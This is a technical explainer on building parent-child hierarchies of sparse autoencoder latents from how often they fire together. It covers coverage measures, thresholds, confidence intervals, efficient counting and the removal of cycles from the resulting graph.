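# Inferring parent and child features from how sparse autoencoder latents fire together

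## Parents, children and sparse autoencoder latents

At each layer, a neural network represents each piece of its input as a list of numbers called an activation vector. In a language model the pieces are tokens, which are words or word fragments. In a vision model they are usually patches, which are small squares of the image. Single positions in an activation vector rarely correspond to anything a person could name. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network trained to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Many of those entries do correspond to nameable things, such as dogs or legal language.

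The dictionary is a flat list, though, so it doesn't record that the entry for dogs belongs under an entry for animals. One way to recover such relations is to run many texts or images through the SAE and note which entries are active together. If the animal entry is active nearly every time the dog entry is, but not vice versa, then animal is a candidate parent and dog its candidate child.

### How an SAE rebuilds an activation vector

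The dictionary has to be larger than the vector because networks seem to store more concepts than they have neurons. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) starts from the widely used hypothesis that a model represents each concept as a direction in activation space and fits in the extra concepts by letting the directions overlap slightly. A single neuron then responds to a mixture of concepts. An SAE spreads this mixture over many more latents, only a few of which are active at once.

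It does so in two steps. An encoder multiplies the activation vector *x* by a matrix, adds a constant vector and applies a function σ that sets most of the results to zero. A decoder then builds an approximation of *x* out of what remains:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

The vector *f(x)* has one number for each entry of the dictionary, zero or positive. These entries are the SAE's latents (many papers call them features). The decoder matrix holds one column per latent, the latent's decoder direction *d*, so the second equation is a weighted sum of directions:

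$$\hat{x} = b_{dec} + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Suppose an SAE for a language model has one latent for animals and one for dogs. On the token "terrier", the animal latent has activation 3, the dog latent has activation 5, and every other latent has activation 0. The reconstruction is then the constant vector plus three times the animal direction plus five times the dog direction.

Training makes the squared distance between *x* and its reconstruction small while keeping most activations at zero. Many SAEs also hold every decoder direction at length one. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) explains that if the lengths were free, training could lower a penalty on activation size by shrinking the activations and stretching the directions to match, without making anything sparser. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard training imposes no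 hierarchy on the latents. If an animal latent and a dog latent end up firing in a nested pattern, that pattern comes from the data and from the pressure to use few latents.

### When a latent fires

A latent fires on an input when its activation is above a stated threshold, usually zero. Its firing frequency is the share of all inputs on which it fires. If an animal latent fires on 20,000 of a million tokens, its firing frequency is 2%. A dog latent that fires on 1,000 of the same million tokens has a firing frequency of 0.1%. A latent with a high firing frequency is called dense.

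L0 is the average number of latents that fire per input, which equals the sum of all the latents' firing frequencies. Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, trained an SAE with 8,192 latents on image patches and allowed 12 latents per patch on average, so the average latent fires on about 0.15% of patches.

Which latents fire depends on σ. The oldest common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. ReLU alone does not make the result sparse, so training adds an L1 penalty, a loss term proportional to the sum of the activations. The researcher chooses the size of the penalty and measures the resulting L0 afterwards. The penalty also pushes every positive activation towards zero, including those that ought to be large.

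In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the penalty with TopK, a rule that keeps the *k* largest values on each input and sets the rest to zero. L0 is then *k* by construction. BatchTopK, from Bussmann and colleagues, keeps the *n* × *k* largest values across a batch of *n* inputs, so L0 averages *k* but can vary between inputs. In their tests, some tokens had one active latent and others more than 80.

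A small invented case shows how far the rules can differ. Here are the encoder's outputs for four latents on two tokens, before σ:

| Token | dog | animal | outdoors | legal text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "terrier" | 5.0 | 3.0 | 0.4 | −1.0 |
| "the" | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | −2.0 |

With ReLU, the dog, animal and outdoors latents fire on "terrier", and animal and outdoors fire on "the". With TopK and *k* = 2, outdoors no longer fires on "terrier", but nothing changes on "the", because TopK keeps the two largest values on each token, however small. BatchTopK with *k* = 2 keeps the four largest values in the table, so three latents fire on "terrier" and only outdoors fires on "the". Three real SAEs would have different encoders, but using the same numbers here isolates the effect of the rule. The animal latent fires on "the" under two of the three rules, at a strength of 0.2, and a plain count of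 firings gives that 0.2 the same weight as the 3.0 on "terrier".

TopK also keeps a latent with a positive value from firing when *k* others have larger values, so a general latent can fail to fire on exactly those inputs where many specific latents are strong. With BatchTopK, whether a latent fires on one token during training also depends on the other tokens in the batch. Bussmann and colleagues remove this dependence after training by averaging the smallest activation kept in each batch over many batches and using the result as one fixed threshold for every latent. The appendix of *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the same method, with a ReLU before the selection. JumpReLU, a related design, learns a separate threshold for each latent. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes JumpReLU and BatchTopK as the leading architectures of the time.

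### Parents and children

Chanin and colleagues define hierarchy as implication, meaning that feature 1 is the parent of feature 2 if feature 1 is active whenever feature 2 is. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, define the relation between concepts. The parent is the more general concept, the child is a more specific one within its scope, and the child's presence "typically implies" the parent's. Cao and colleagues compare the relation to inheritance in programming, where a class "Dog" that extends a class "Animal" has everything "Animal" has.

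The implication must hold in only one direction. "Animal" is more general than "dog" because every dog is an animal but most animals are not dogs. If the implication holds in both directions, the two latents fire on the same inputs, so neither is a parent and they may be duplicates. A child can also have several parents, since a puppy is both a dog and a young animal. Grandien and colleagues therefore arrange concepts in a graph that allows many parents per child. Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Trees Are Not Enough* that a tree, which allows each child only one parent, leaves out relations that a child needs.

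Three different relations can make one concept imply another. In the clearest case, the child is a kind of the parent, as a dog is a kind of animal. This implication follows from what the words mean, so it holds in any collection of texts or images.

The child can also be a part of the parent. Wittenmayer and colleagues give the example of "turtle shell", which is a part of "turtle", whereas "leatherback turtle" is a kind of turtle. The implication from part to whole has exceptions, such as an empty shell on a beach, and whether it runs in only one direction depends on the size of the inputs. In single patches, shell implies turtle but not the reverse, since a patch can show the turtle's head without its shell. In whole images, the implication runs almost equally in both directions, because a picture of a turtle nearly always includes its shell. Grandien and colleagues accept a slightly wider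 range of children, including a tennis racket as a specific aspect of tennis, though they grant that one can be sure something is a racket but unsure whether it is for tennis or squash.

Lastly, two latents can fire together merely because the things they represent often appear together. In many photographs a cow stands in a field, so "cow" comes close to implying "field", although a cow is neither a kind of field nor a part of one. The implication would disappear in a collection of photographs taken inside barns. Wittenmayer and colleagues count firings patch by patch partly to exclude such pairs, since a patch filled by a cow's flank contains no grass. Counting token by token is less effective at excluding them in text, because the activation vector at a token also carries information about earlier tokens, and a latent for the general topic of a passage can fire on words unrelated to that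 topic.

### Concepts in the world and firings in the model

The method measures only whether one numbered latent fires on most of the inputs where another does. This pattern can differ in several ways from a real relation between concepts, such as the fact that dogs are animals.

Anyone who interprets an edge between two latents relies on the latents' names, and a name can describe a minority of what a latent does. People usually name a latent after the inputs that activate it most strongly, and its other firings may look different. One Anthropic latent is named after the Golden Gate Bridge, but *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that most of the time it is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. To measure this kind of mismatch, Gao and colleagues derived a simple rule for each latent from patterns of tokens, then computed the rule's precision (how often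 the latent fires where the rule matches) and recall (how many of the latent's firings the rule catches). One latent's rule had precision 0.97 and recall 0.56, so it was almost always right where it applied but missed 44% of the firings. Another latent's rule had precision 0.06 and recall 0.05.

A latent can also fail to fire where its concept is present. Chanin and colleagues found a latent in an SAE for Google's Gemma 2 2B that tracks words beginning with S fairly well, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.81. It does not fire on "short". Instead, a latent for that word fires and supplies the "starts with S" direction itself, an effect they named feature absorption. As a result, the two latents' firings do not show that "short" always implies "starts with S".

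A graph of latents can also contain parent-child edges that don't belong in a taxonomy of the world. In a graph that Grandien and colleagues built for CLIP, a vision model trained to match images to captions, a latent for "pool" has swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards among its children. Billiards tables and swimming pools look nothing alike, but the captions taught the model to associate the word "pool" with both. Another group of latents in the same graph places angels among the birds, probably because of the wings. These edges are errors if the aim is a taxonomy of the world. For someone studying how CLIP organises images, they are findings, and arguably more interesting than the edges a dictionary or encyclopaedia could have supplied.

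### What the graph is for

The most obvious reason to want a graph of parent and child latents is the size of SAEs. Gao et al. trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4. Templeton et al. (2026; first released by Anthropic in 2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, though by Gao et al.'s account about 12 million of those still fired. Larger dictionaries also tend to split broad concepts into finer ones, such as "math" into "algebra" and "geometry", and a flat list doesn't show how the pieces are related. With a graph, a reader can start from a general latent and work down to the specific ones.

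The graph can also help to name latents. Wittenmayer and colleagues name a latent by finding the word whose CLIP direction is closest to the latent's decoder direction. This works for general concepts but fails for many specific ones, because a child's direction may contain only what the child adds to its parent. If the turtle latent already supplies "turtle", the leatherback latent need only supply the difference, which may not resemble any word. Wittenmayer and colleagues therefore add the directions of all the parents to the child's own before looking for the closest word. Human annotators' labels matched the resulting names much better than they matched randomly drawn names, though random names are a weak baseline.

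The third use is steering, which means changing a model's output by editing its activations while it runs. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a report on SAE tools for the Qwen language models, gives the usual formula:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,d$$

Here *h* is the activation vector, *d* the decoder direction of the chosen latent, and α the strength. A positive α amplifies the concept and a negative one suppresses it. Wittenmayer and colleagues used their named latents to remove a cake from a picture's caption while keeping the drink beside it, and to remove the drink while keeping the cake. A concept spread over many latents is harder to steer, because suppressing the animal latent but not the dog, cat and horse latents suppresses only part of the concept. Grandien and colleagues expect a hierarchy to help here, since the user could see from it which latents to change together.

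There is some evidence that related latents steer better as a group. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, examined the usual practice of ranking latents by a statistical score and steering with the top of the list. They found that lengthening the list from 100 to 1,500 latents soon stopped helping, and that some lists with a randomly drawn half did better than the strict top 100. They then gave some of the places on the list to latents whose decoder directions were close to those of the best-ranked ones. On Llama 2 7B, with one of the ranking methods, this raised the success rate at making output less toxic from 80.8% to 85.3%. On Gemma 2 2B, the rate barely changed, from 73.77% to 73.79%. Because they grouped latents by the similarity of their decoder directions, the result supports steering with families of latents but doesn't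 show whether families found through shared firing would work as well.

Researchers can also build a hierarchy into an SAE during training. In Cao and colleagues' Tree SAE, a child can fire only if its assigned parent fires. The architecture in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) puts a general SAE above smaller, specialised ones. The procedure described here instead takes a flat SAE that has already been trained and infers parent-child relations from when its latents fire.

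## Counting how often latents fire together

Take a candidate parent, a candidate child and a large number of inputs. On each input, both latents fire, only the child fires, only the parent fires, or neither does. Suppose someone runs an SAE on 1,000,000 tokens of text. Its animal latent fires on 20,000 of them, its dog latent on 1,000, and both on 950. The remaining counts follow by subtraction:

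| | dog fires | dog doesn't fire | total |
|---|---|---|---|
| animal fires | 950 | 19,050 | 20,000 |
| animal doesn't fire | 50 | 979,950 | 980,000 |
| total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Coverage is the share of the child's firings on which the parent also fires. If $n_{pc}$ is the number of inputs on which both fire and $n_c$ the number on which the child fires, then:

$$\text{coverage}(p \to c) = P(p\text{ fires} \mid c\text{ fires}) = \frac{n_{pc}}{n_c}$$

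With animal as the parent of dog, the probability that the animal latent fires given that the dog latent does is 950/1,000 = 0.95. The reverse probability is 950/20,000 = 0.0475. The difference between the two determines the direction of the edge. The dog latent fires only 1,000 times, so the reverse probability could be at most 1,000/20,000 = 0.05, and its low value isn't evidence against the pair.

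The two ratios don't use the largest number in the table, 979,950, which counts the tokens on which neither latent fires. Adding a million tokens of legal text on which neither fires would therefore leave both ratios unchanged. For the same reason, coverage alone can't show whether 950 joint firings are more than chance would produce, which would be about 20 if the two latents were unrelated. Showing that requires a correction for firing frequency.

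### Tokens, patches and whole documents

A token count includes only cases where both latents fire on the same token. In "the terrier barked", the dog latent might fire on "terrier" and the animal latent only on "barked", so the count would miss the pair. One could instead count the documents in which each latent fires on at least one token, which would include this example.

Counting over large units, such as whole documents, makes unrelated latents appear to fire together. Suppose a latent unrelated to dogs fires at random on 0.5% of tokens, and each document has 500 tokens. The latent fires at least once in $1 - 0.995^{500}$, or about 92%, of the documents, so its document-level coverage of the dog latent, and of every other latent unrelated to it, is about 0.92. The firings of real latents tend to cluster in certain documents, which lowers the figure, but any latent that fires a little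 in most documents will look like a parent of almost every other latent.

Whole images have the same problem, which is why Wittenmayer and colleagues use patches. They split each image into 196 patches and run the SAE on each one separately. They first smooth the patch vectors, using a second vision model (DINO) to judge which patches are alike, so that patches showing similar things get similar vectors. This mixes cow patches mostly with other cow patches, so it shouldn't bring back the false edge between cow and field.

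Patch counts can miss true parents, though. In a wedding photograph, a bouquet latent may fire on the flowers and a wedding latent mostly on the dress. Finding that relation requires counting over whole images and using another method to remove pairs like cows and fields, which appear in the same images but aren't parent and child.

Sometimes the SAE's training data determines the unit for counting. Grandien and colleagues trained SAEs on CLIP and DINOv2 vectors that each summarise a whole image, so each image gives only one set of firings. They also trained SAEs on Gemma 4 E2B, a Google model that takes images and text, where each image gives 280 patches. The differences between SAE designs were broadly the same in all three cases. This is weak evidence that the choice of unit matters little for such comparisons, because the underlying models differed too.

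### How strong a firing has to be

Zero is the usual threshold because it needs no tuning, but it makes a parent activation of 0.01 count as much as one of 10. Cao and colleagues give an example from an SAE for GPT-2 small. One latent fires mainly on words about time, such as "weekdays" and "morning", but has perfect coverage of another latent that fires on "Republican" and "Democrat". The time latent fires only weakly on the political words, and the two concepts have no evident connection.

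A higher threshold would remove that pair but might also remove real ones. Suppose the animal latent's activation is below 0.5 on 200 of the 950 tokens it shares with the dog latent. Requiring at least 0.5 from the animal latent lowers coverage from 0.95 to 0.75. If those 200 activations are noise, 0.75 is the better estimate. But they could also be faint because of soft absorption, where the parent gets weaker as the child gets stronger, and then the higher threshold makes coverage too low for a real pair. The counts are the same in both cases, so it makes sense to compute coverage at two or three thresholds and read the tokens that are counted at one threshold but not another.

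An SAE trained with TopK may have more than *k* positive values on an input before TopK discards the smaller ones, so even with a threshold of zero, one must choose whether to count latents as firing before or after that step. Grandien and colleagues apply TopK with *k* = 64 to every SAE they compare, then count a latent as firing if its activation exceeds zero. This matches how most of their SAEs were trained and gives them all the same sparsity. It also avoids having to decide whether the extra positive values are meaningful, which they consider unclear.

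BatchTopK raises a further difficulty, since whether a latent fires on a token depends on the other tokens in the batch. Shuffling the corpus would change the four counts. The single fixed threshold that Bussmann and colleagues introduced removes this dependence, but an individual latent may then fire somewhat more or less often than it did under the batch rule. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, calibrates a separate threshold for each latent instead:

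1. Run the SAE with BatchTopK on 5 million tokens and record how often each latent fires.
2. For each latent, find the threshold that its values before BatchTopK exceed equally often, or as nearly so as possible.
3. From then on, say that the latent fires on a token if and only if its value exceeds its own threshold, whatever else is in the batch.

If the dog latent fires on 0.1% of tokens under BatchTopK, it fires 5,000 times in the calibration set, so its threshold is about its 5,000th-largest value. Levinson calls this an equal-error-rate criterion. Because the latent fires equally often under both rules, the threshold adds as many tokens as it drops.

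This keeps the row and column totals of the table close to what they were under BatchTopK, which helps any statistic computed from them. It doesn't guarantee that the latent fires on the same tokens. It is also unreliable for rare latents, because the threshold for a latent that fires once per million tokens is based on five values.

### Which inputs to count on

Coverage depends on the model, the SAE and the corpus. Suppose the dog latent also fires on "hot dog", where the animal latent doesn't. In general web text, this might account for the 50 misses out of 1,000. In a corpus heavy with recipes, "hot dog" might supply 400 of every 1,000 dog firings, and coverage could not exceed 0.60. Both numbers are correct for their corpus, so the sensible default is to measure coverage on text similar to what the graph will be used on. A large difference in coverage between two corpora suggests that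 the child latent responds to more than one thing.

Wittenmayer and colleagues count co-firing on roughly 2 billion patches from CC12M, the collection of captioned web images on which they trained the SAE. Reusing the training data gives rare latents as many firings as possible, but some of the co-firing may reflect how the SAE fitted that particular data. The effect is probably small with 2 billion patches and only 8,192 latents, but measuring it would require fresh data. Levinson, by contrast, trained on 100 million tokens of web text and counted on 35 million new ones.

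Grandien and colleagues train their SAEs on one set of images, build the graph from 500,000 others, and evaluate it on a further 500,000. Evaluating on separate images matters even when the SAE has never seen the counting data, because a search through millions of pairs picks out some whose coverage is high by chance. The data should be split by document or image, because neighbouring tokens and patches resemble each other, and scattering them across the building and evaluation sets would weaken the check.

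### Weighting by activation strength

Plain coverage gives every firing of the child the same weight. Wittenmayer and colleagues weight each one by the child's activation $a_c$:

$$C_{pc} = \frac{\sum_{t:\ p\text{ and }c\text{ fire}} a_c(t)}{\sum_{t:\ c\text{ fires}} a_c(t)}$$

Suppose the dog latent averages 5 on the 950 tokens where the animal latent also fires, and 1 on the other 50. Weighted coverage is then 4,750/4,800 = 0.99, because the dog latent fires only weakly on the tokens the animal latent misses. If the dog latent instead averages 20 on those 50 tokens, weighted coverage falls to 4,750/5,750 = 0.83. So weighting helps when a child's weak firings are mostly noise, and hurts when the parent fails to fire where the child is strongest, as happens in feature absorption. Weighting does not fix the problem with the time latent and the political words, because the formula ignores how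 strongly the parent fires.

Masked cosine similarity, an older measure introduced in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), uses the activation strengths of both latents. One computes the cosine similarity between the activations of latents A and B on all the tokens where A fires, then repeats this on the tokens where B fires and keeps the larger value. The similarity is 1 when the activations are proportional to each other and 0 when the latents never fire together. If the dog and animal latents each fired at one constant strength, the similarity would be 0.97 on the dog tokens and 0.22 on the animal tokens, so the final score would be 0.97. We can tell from this score that the latents are closely related, but not which one is the parent.

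Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, made the measure directed by using only the tokens where the child fires:

$$\text{MCS}(p \to c) = \frac{\sum_{t:\ c\text{ fires}} a_p(t)\,a_c(t)}{\sqrt{\sum_{t:\ c\text{ fires}} a_p(t)^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_{t:\ c\text{ fires}} a_c(t)^2}}$$

They also multiplied the result by the ratio of the child's maximum activation to the parent's, hoping to give less weight to pairs that involve barely active latents. The ratio lowers the score when the child is weak, but raises it when the parent is weak, because the parent's maximum is in the denominator.

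Five invented pairs show how the three measures differ. Each row gives the activations on the four tokens where the child fires:

| Case | Child | Parent | Coverage | Weighted coverage | Directed MCS, unscaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent always fires | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Parent always fires, but faintly | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
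| Parent missing where child is weak | 8, 8, 8, 1 | 3, 3, 3, 0 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Parent missing where child is strong | 2, 2, 2, 8 | 3, 3, 3, 0 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Parent weakens as child strengthens | 1, 2, 6, 8 | 6, 5, 2, 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.43 |

None of the measures separates the first two rows, since multiplying all the parent's activations by the same number doesn't change cosine similarity. Only masked cosine similarity changes in the last row. It's debatable whether it should, because a low score there shows that the two strengths conflict but also counts against a parent that never failed to fire.

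Cao and colleagues compared four versions of the directed measure, with or without the scaling and using either real activations or 1 for every firing. They scored each version by how many of its pairs had both decoder directions close to the child's concept. The version without scaling that set every firing to 1 did best at every sparsity level, and the version with scaling and real activations did worst. They ran the test on their own Tree SAEs, in which a child can't fire without its assigned parent, so the ranking may not carry over to flat dictionaries.

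In the best-performing version, every activation equals 1, so the numerator becomes $n_{pc}$, the denominator becomes $\sqrt{n_{pc}}\sqrt{n_c}$, and the score is the square root of coverage. The score and coverage rank pairs identically, but their values aren't interchangeable, since a score of 0.60 corresponds to a coverage of 0.36.

Grandien and colleagues built graphs with both weighted coverage and masked cosine similarity. The main comparisons between SAE designs held under both measures. The graphs from masked cosine similarity had lower plain coverage, as expected, but also a weaker correlation between parent and child strengths, which is surprising because masked cosine similarity uses those strengths. One SAE design gave an empty graph under weighted coverage. Masked cosine similarity produced a graph for that design, but its edges made no semantic sense. The evidence favours some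 form of coverage.

### How many firings are enough

A coverage of 0.90 can come from 18 joint firings out of 20 or from 1,800 out of 2,000, and the first is much less certain. Wilson's formula gives a suitable 95% interval. With *n* for the child's support, $\hat{p}$ for the observed coverage and *z* = 1.96, the limits are:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

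| Joint firings / support | Coverage | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 18 / 20 | 0.90 | 0.70 to 0.97 |
| 20 / 20 | 1.00 | 0.84 to 1.00 |
| 180 / 200 | 0.90 | 0.85 to 0.93 |
| 1,800 / 2,000 | 0.90 | 0.89 to 0.91 |
| 950 / 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.93 to 0.96 |

The simpler textbook interval, $\hat{p} \pm z\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n}$, fails here. For 18 out of 20 its upper limit is 1.03, and for 20 out of 20 its width is zero.

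Grandien and colleagues discard every latent that fires on fewer than 20 of their 500,000 samples, because conditional probabilities for rarer latents are unreliable. Judging by the table, this minimum seems low. Even if the parent fires all 20 times the child does, the lower limit on coverage is only 0.84, and it doesn't reach 0.90 until the child has fired 35 times and the parent fires all 35 times. But a higher minimum would exclude more of the dictionary, including the most specific latents, for which a parent would be most informative. One alternative is to keep the minimum low and judge each pair by the lower limit of its interval.

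The interval also assumes that the firings are independent, which they rarely are. Twenty firings of a dog latent may all come from one article about a dog show, in which case they are weak evidence about other articles. A simple check is to count the distinct documents or images behind a child's support. A more thorough check is to repeatedly resample whole documents with replacement, recompute coverage each time, and measure how much it varies.

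The interval also does not account for searching over many pairs. Suppose many pairs have a true coverage of 0.75 and a support of 20. About 9% of them will have 18 or more joint firings by chance, and a cut-off of 0.90 will keep only these. On a second sample, their coverage will fall to about 0.75 on average, so it helps to re-measure the surviving edges on held-out data.

### Counting every pair at once

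Nobody needs to go through the pairs one by one. Write the firings as a matrix *F* with one row per token and one column per latent, containing 1 where the latent fires and 0 elsewhere. The product $F^\top F$ then holds every joint count, with each latent's own firing count on the diagonal. Under ReLU, the earlier tokens "terrier" and "the", with the latents in the order dog, animal, outdoors and legal text, give:

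$$F = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1&0\\ 0&1&1&0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad F^\top F = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1&0\\ 1&2&2&0\\ 1&2&2&0\\ 0&0&0&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Dividing each column by its diagonal entry gives coverage, the fraction of the child's firings (column) in which the parent (row) also fires. Animal and outdoors both cover dog completely, but dog fires only once in these counts.

The other measures come from similar matrix products. If *A* holds the activations themselves, $F^\top A$ gives the numerators of weighted coverage and $A^\top A$ gives those of masked cosine similarity. Storing the non-zero activations rather than only the counts takes more disk space, but it lets you try other thresholds without rerunning the model.

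Counting takes little compute because few latents fire on each token. A token on which 64 latents fire affects only 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries of the count matrix, however large the dictionary is. Levinson's SAE for GPT-2 large has 20,480 latents and an L0 of 64, so counting over 35 million tokens takes about 140 billion additions. Multiplying out the zeros as well would take about 100,000 times as many operations. When L0 varies between tokens, as with BatchTopK, the total is somewhat higher for the same average L0, because the number of additions per token grows with the square of the number of firing latents.

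Memory becomes the harder limit as dictionaries grow. Levinson's 20,480 latents make about 209 million pairs, and a full matrix with four bytes per entry takes 1.7 gigabytes. The matrix for his 65,536-latent SAE for Gemma 2 9B takes 17 gigabytes, and one for the 16 million latents that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 would take about a petabyte. The counts should be stored as integers, because a 32-bit floating-point counter stops increasing at 16,777,216, where adding 1 gives the same number back. A dense latent can easily pass this on a large corpus.

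Levinson calls his scan of the Gemma SAE underpowered because it used only 5 million tokens. His statistic was a correlation averaged over all pairs, and two average latents of that SAE would fire together by chance on only about 12 of those tokens. Coverage can be estimated from fewer tokens, because the precision of the estimate depends only on how many tokens the child fires on, and an average latent fires on about 7,600. The estimate is still less precise for rare latents.

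One way to handle very large dictionaries is to sample each latent's firings. A thousand firings are enough to estimate a coverage of 0.95 to within about 1.4 percentage points, so there is little reason to use all the firings of a common child. For each latent, one can draw up to 1,000 firings at random, count which other latents fire on those tokens, and keep only the most frequent few as candidate parents. With an L0 of 64, this takes at most 64,000 additions per child, and the full matrix never has to be stored.

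## Turning conditional probabilities into a graph

Counting gives one coverage value for every ordered pair of latents. Building a graph from these values requires rules for which pairs get an edge, which latent in a pair is the parent, and which edges to delete afterwards.

Take five latents from the invented SAE. On the million tokens, the animal latent fires 20,000 times, a pet latent 8,000 times, the dog latent 1,000 times, a second dog latent 980 times and a terrier latent 100 times. Each cell gives the coverage with the row as parent and the column as child:

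| Parent \ child | animal | pet | dog | dog 2 | terrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal | – | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| pet | 0.26 | – | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| dog | 0.05 | 0.11 | – | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| dog 2 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.94 | – | 0.91 |
| terrier | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.09 | – |

With a cut-off of 0.9, ten cells become edges. Only three of them will be left once the graph is tidy.

### Choosing a cut-off

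The basic rule is older than SAEs. Sanderson and Croft (1999), in *Deriving concept hierarchies from text*, wanted to arrange the words and phrases in a set of documents into menus that run from general to specific. They first made term *x* the parent of term *y* if *x* occurred in every document that contained *y*, but not the other way round:

$$P(x \mid y) = 1, \qquad P(y \mid x) < 1$$

Many sensible pairs just missed the first condition because *y* occurred a few times without *x*, so Sanderson and Croft relaxed it to $P(x \mid y) \ge 0.8$, a value they chose by looking informally at pairs of terms. For each search query they took the 500 best-matching documents and about 2,420 terms, and the rule kept around 200 of the nearly three million possible pairs. For a query about electric cars, they found the entries under "pollution" promising, but thought pairs such as "safety" and "energy"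 less sensible.

Strict implication fails for latents too. No cell in the invented matrix reaches 1, so a cut-off of 1 would give an empty graph. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in 36 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. They tested nested concepts, such as words that begin with "st" and words that begin with "s". When they accepted only latents that fire on every token of a concept, the larger concept had no usable latent in 96% of the nested pairs.

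The published cut-offs are therefore all below 1, and they differ in what they measure:

| | Counted over | Coverage | Cut-off | How they chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanderson and Croft | documents | plain | 0.8 | informal look at pairs of terms |
| Zhang and colleagues | single tokens | plain | 0.7 | by hand, with partial checks of other values |
| Grandien and colleagues | whole images or patches | weighted by child's activation | 0.9 | balance between consistent firing and graph size |

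No study in the table bases its threshold on a comparison of edges with known parent-child relations or with what chance would produce. The thresholds also aren't directly comparable, because counting over whole documents raises coverage and weighting can raise or lower it. The threshold can vary even within one study. When Zhang and colleagues test whether the latent for a letter covers a two-letter beginning such as "st", they require it to fire on only half of those tokens.

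The same cut-off can also mean different things in SAEs of different sparsity. Zhang and colleagues measured how often latents for initial letters fire when a more specific latent for the same letter fires. In TopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents, the average was 0.41 at an L0 of 40, 0.91 at 160 and 0.99 at 640. A cut-off of 0.9 would reject the typical pair at an L0 of 40 and accept it at 160. It would accept nearly every pair at 640, where the latent for one letter fired on at least half of the tokens for each of about nine letters. Any published cut-off should be reported with the SAE's L0.

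### Deciding which latent is the parent

The two coverage values for a pair are the number of joint firings divided by each latent's firing count. The larger value comes from dividing by the smaller count, so if only one direction passes the cut-off, the parent is the latent that fires more often.

The two dog latents pass in both directions, at 0.96 and 0.94. Both values are below 1, so Sanderson and Croft's second condition rules out neither direction, and their rule would make each latent the parent of the other. Sanderson and Lawrie's *Building, Testing, and Applying Concept Hierarchies*, a later chapter on the same method, changes the condition so that the more frequent term is always the parent, and merges two terms only if they always occur together. Under this rule, dog becomes the parent of dog 2 because it fires 20 more times in a million tokens, a difference that another sample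 of text could easily reverse.

Merging two latents when their conditional probabilities pass in both directions seems better, as Zhang and colleagues do. One can then keep the more frequent latent as the representative, or define the merged node as firing whenever either latent does, which is on 1,040 tokens here. The second option requires the stored firings, because pair counts don't show how often three latents fire together.

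Merging can combine distinct features when the corpus is narrow. In a collection of dog-show reports, the animal latent might fire on almost nothing except dogs. The animal and dog latents would then almost always fire together and be merged, although a broader corpus would separate them.

Frequency is also an imperfect guide to generality. Sanderson and Lawrie cite an experiment by Caraballo and Charniak (1999) in which frequency ordered nouns by generality well up to the level of everyday names such as "dog", but much less well above it. For example, "mammal" is more general than "dog", but people write it less often. A latent for the concept of a mammal should still fire on dogs, and so fire more often than the dog latent. But a latent that fires only on the word "mammal" can't become the parent of the dog latent under any of these rules.

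### Removing cycles

A cycle is a path of edges that leads back to where it started, and a hierarchy can't contain one, since no concept is more general than itself. With plain coverage, cycles are easy to remove. An edge that passes in only one direction runs from a more frequent latent to a less frequent one, so every cycle must include at least one pair that passes in both directions. Otherwise, some latent would have to be more frequent than itself. One can remove the cycles by treating all the latents in each cycle as one node, or by keeping only the edges that run from more frequent to less frequent latents.

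This argument fails when coverage is weighted by activation. Suppose latent A fires on 1,000 tokens, latent B on 900, and both on 850. A covers 94% of B's firings and B covers 85% of A's, so with a cut-off of 0.9, A is the parent. Now let A average 5 on the shared tokens and 1 on its others, while B averages 1 on the shared tokens and 3 on its others. Weighted coverage is 0.85 with A as the parent and 0.97 with B, so the edge reverses and the rarer latent becomes the parent.

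Wittenmayer et al. and Grandien et al. both use weighted coverage. Grandien et al. define their graph as acyclic, but their procedure has no explicit step that removes cycles or merges latents that cover each other. A cautious user would add such a step, for instance by also requiring the parent to fire more often than the child.

### Several parents and redundant edges

The invented graph has five edges after the two dog latents are merged. Animal, pet and dog all point to terrier, and animal and pet also point to dog.

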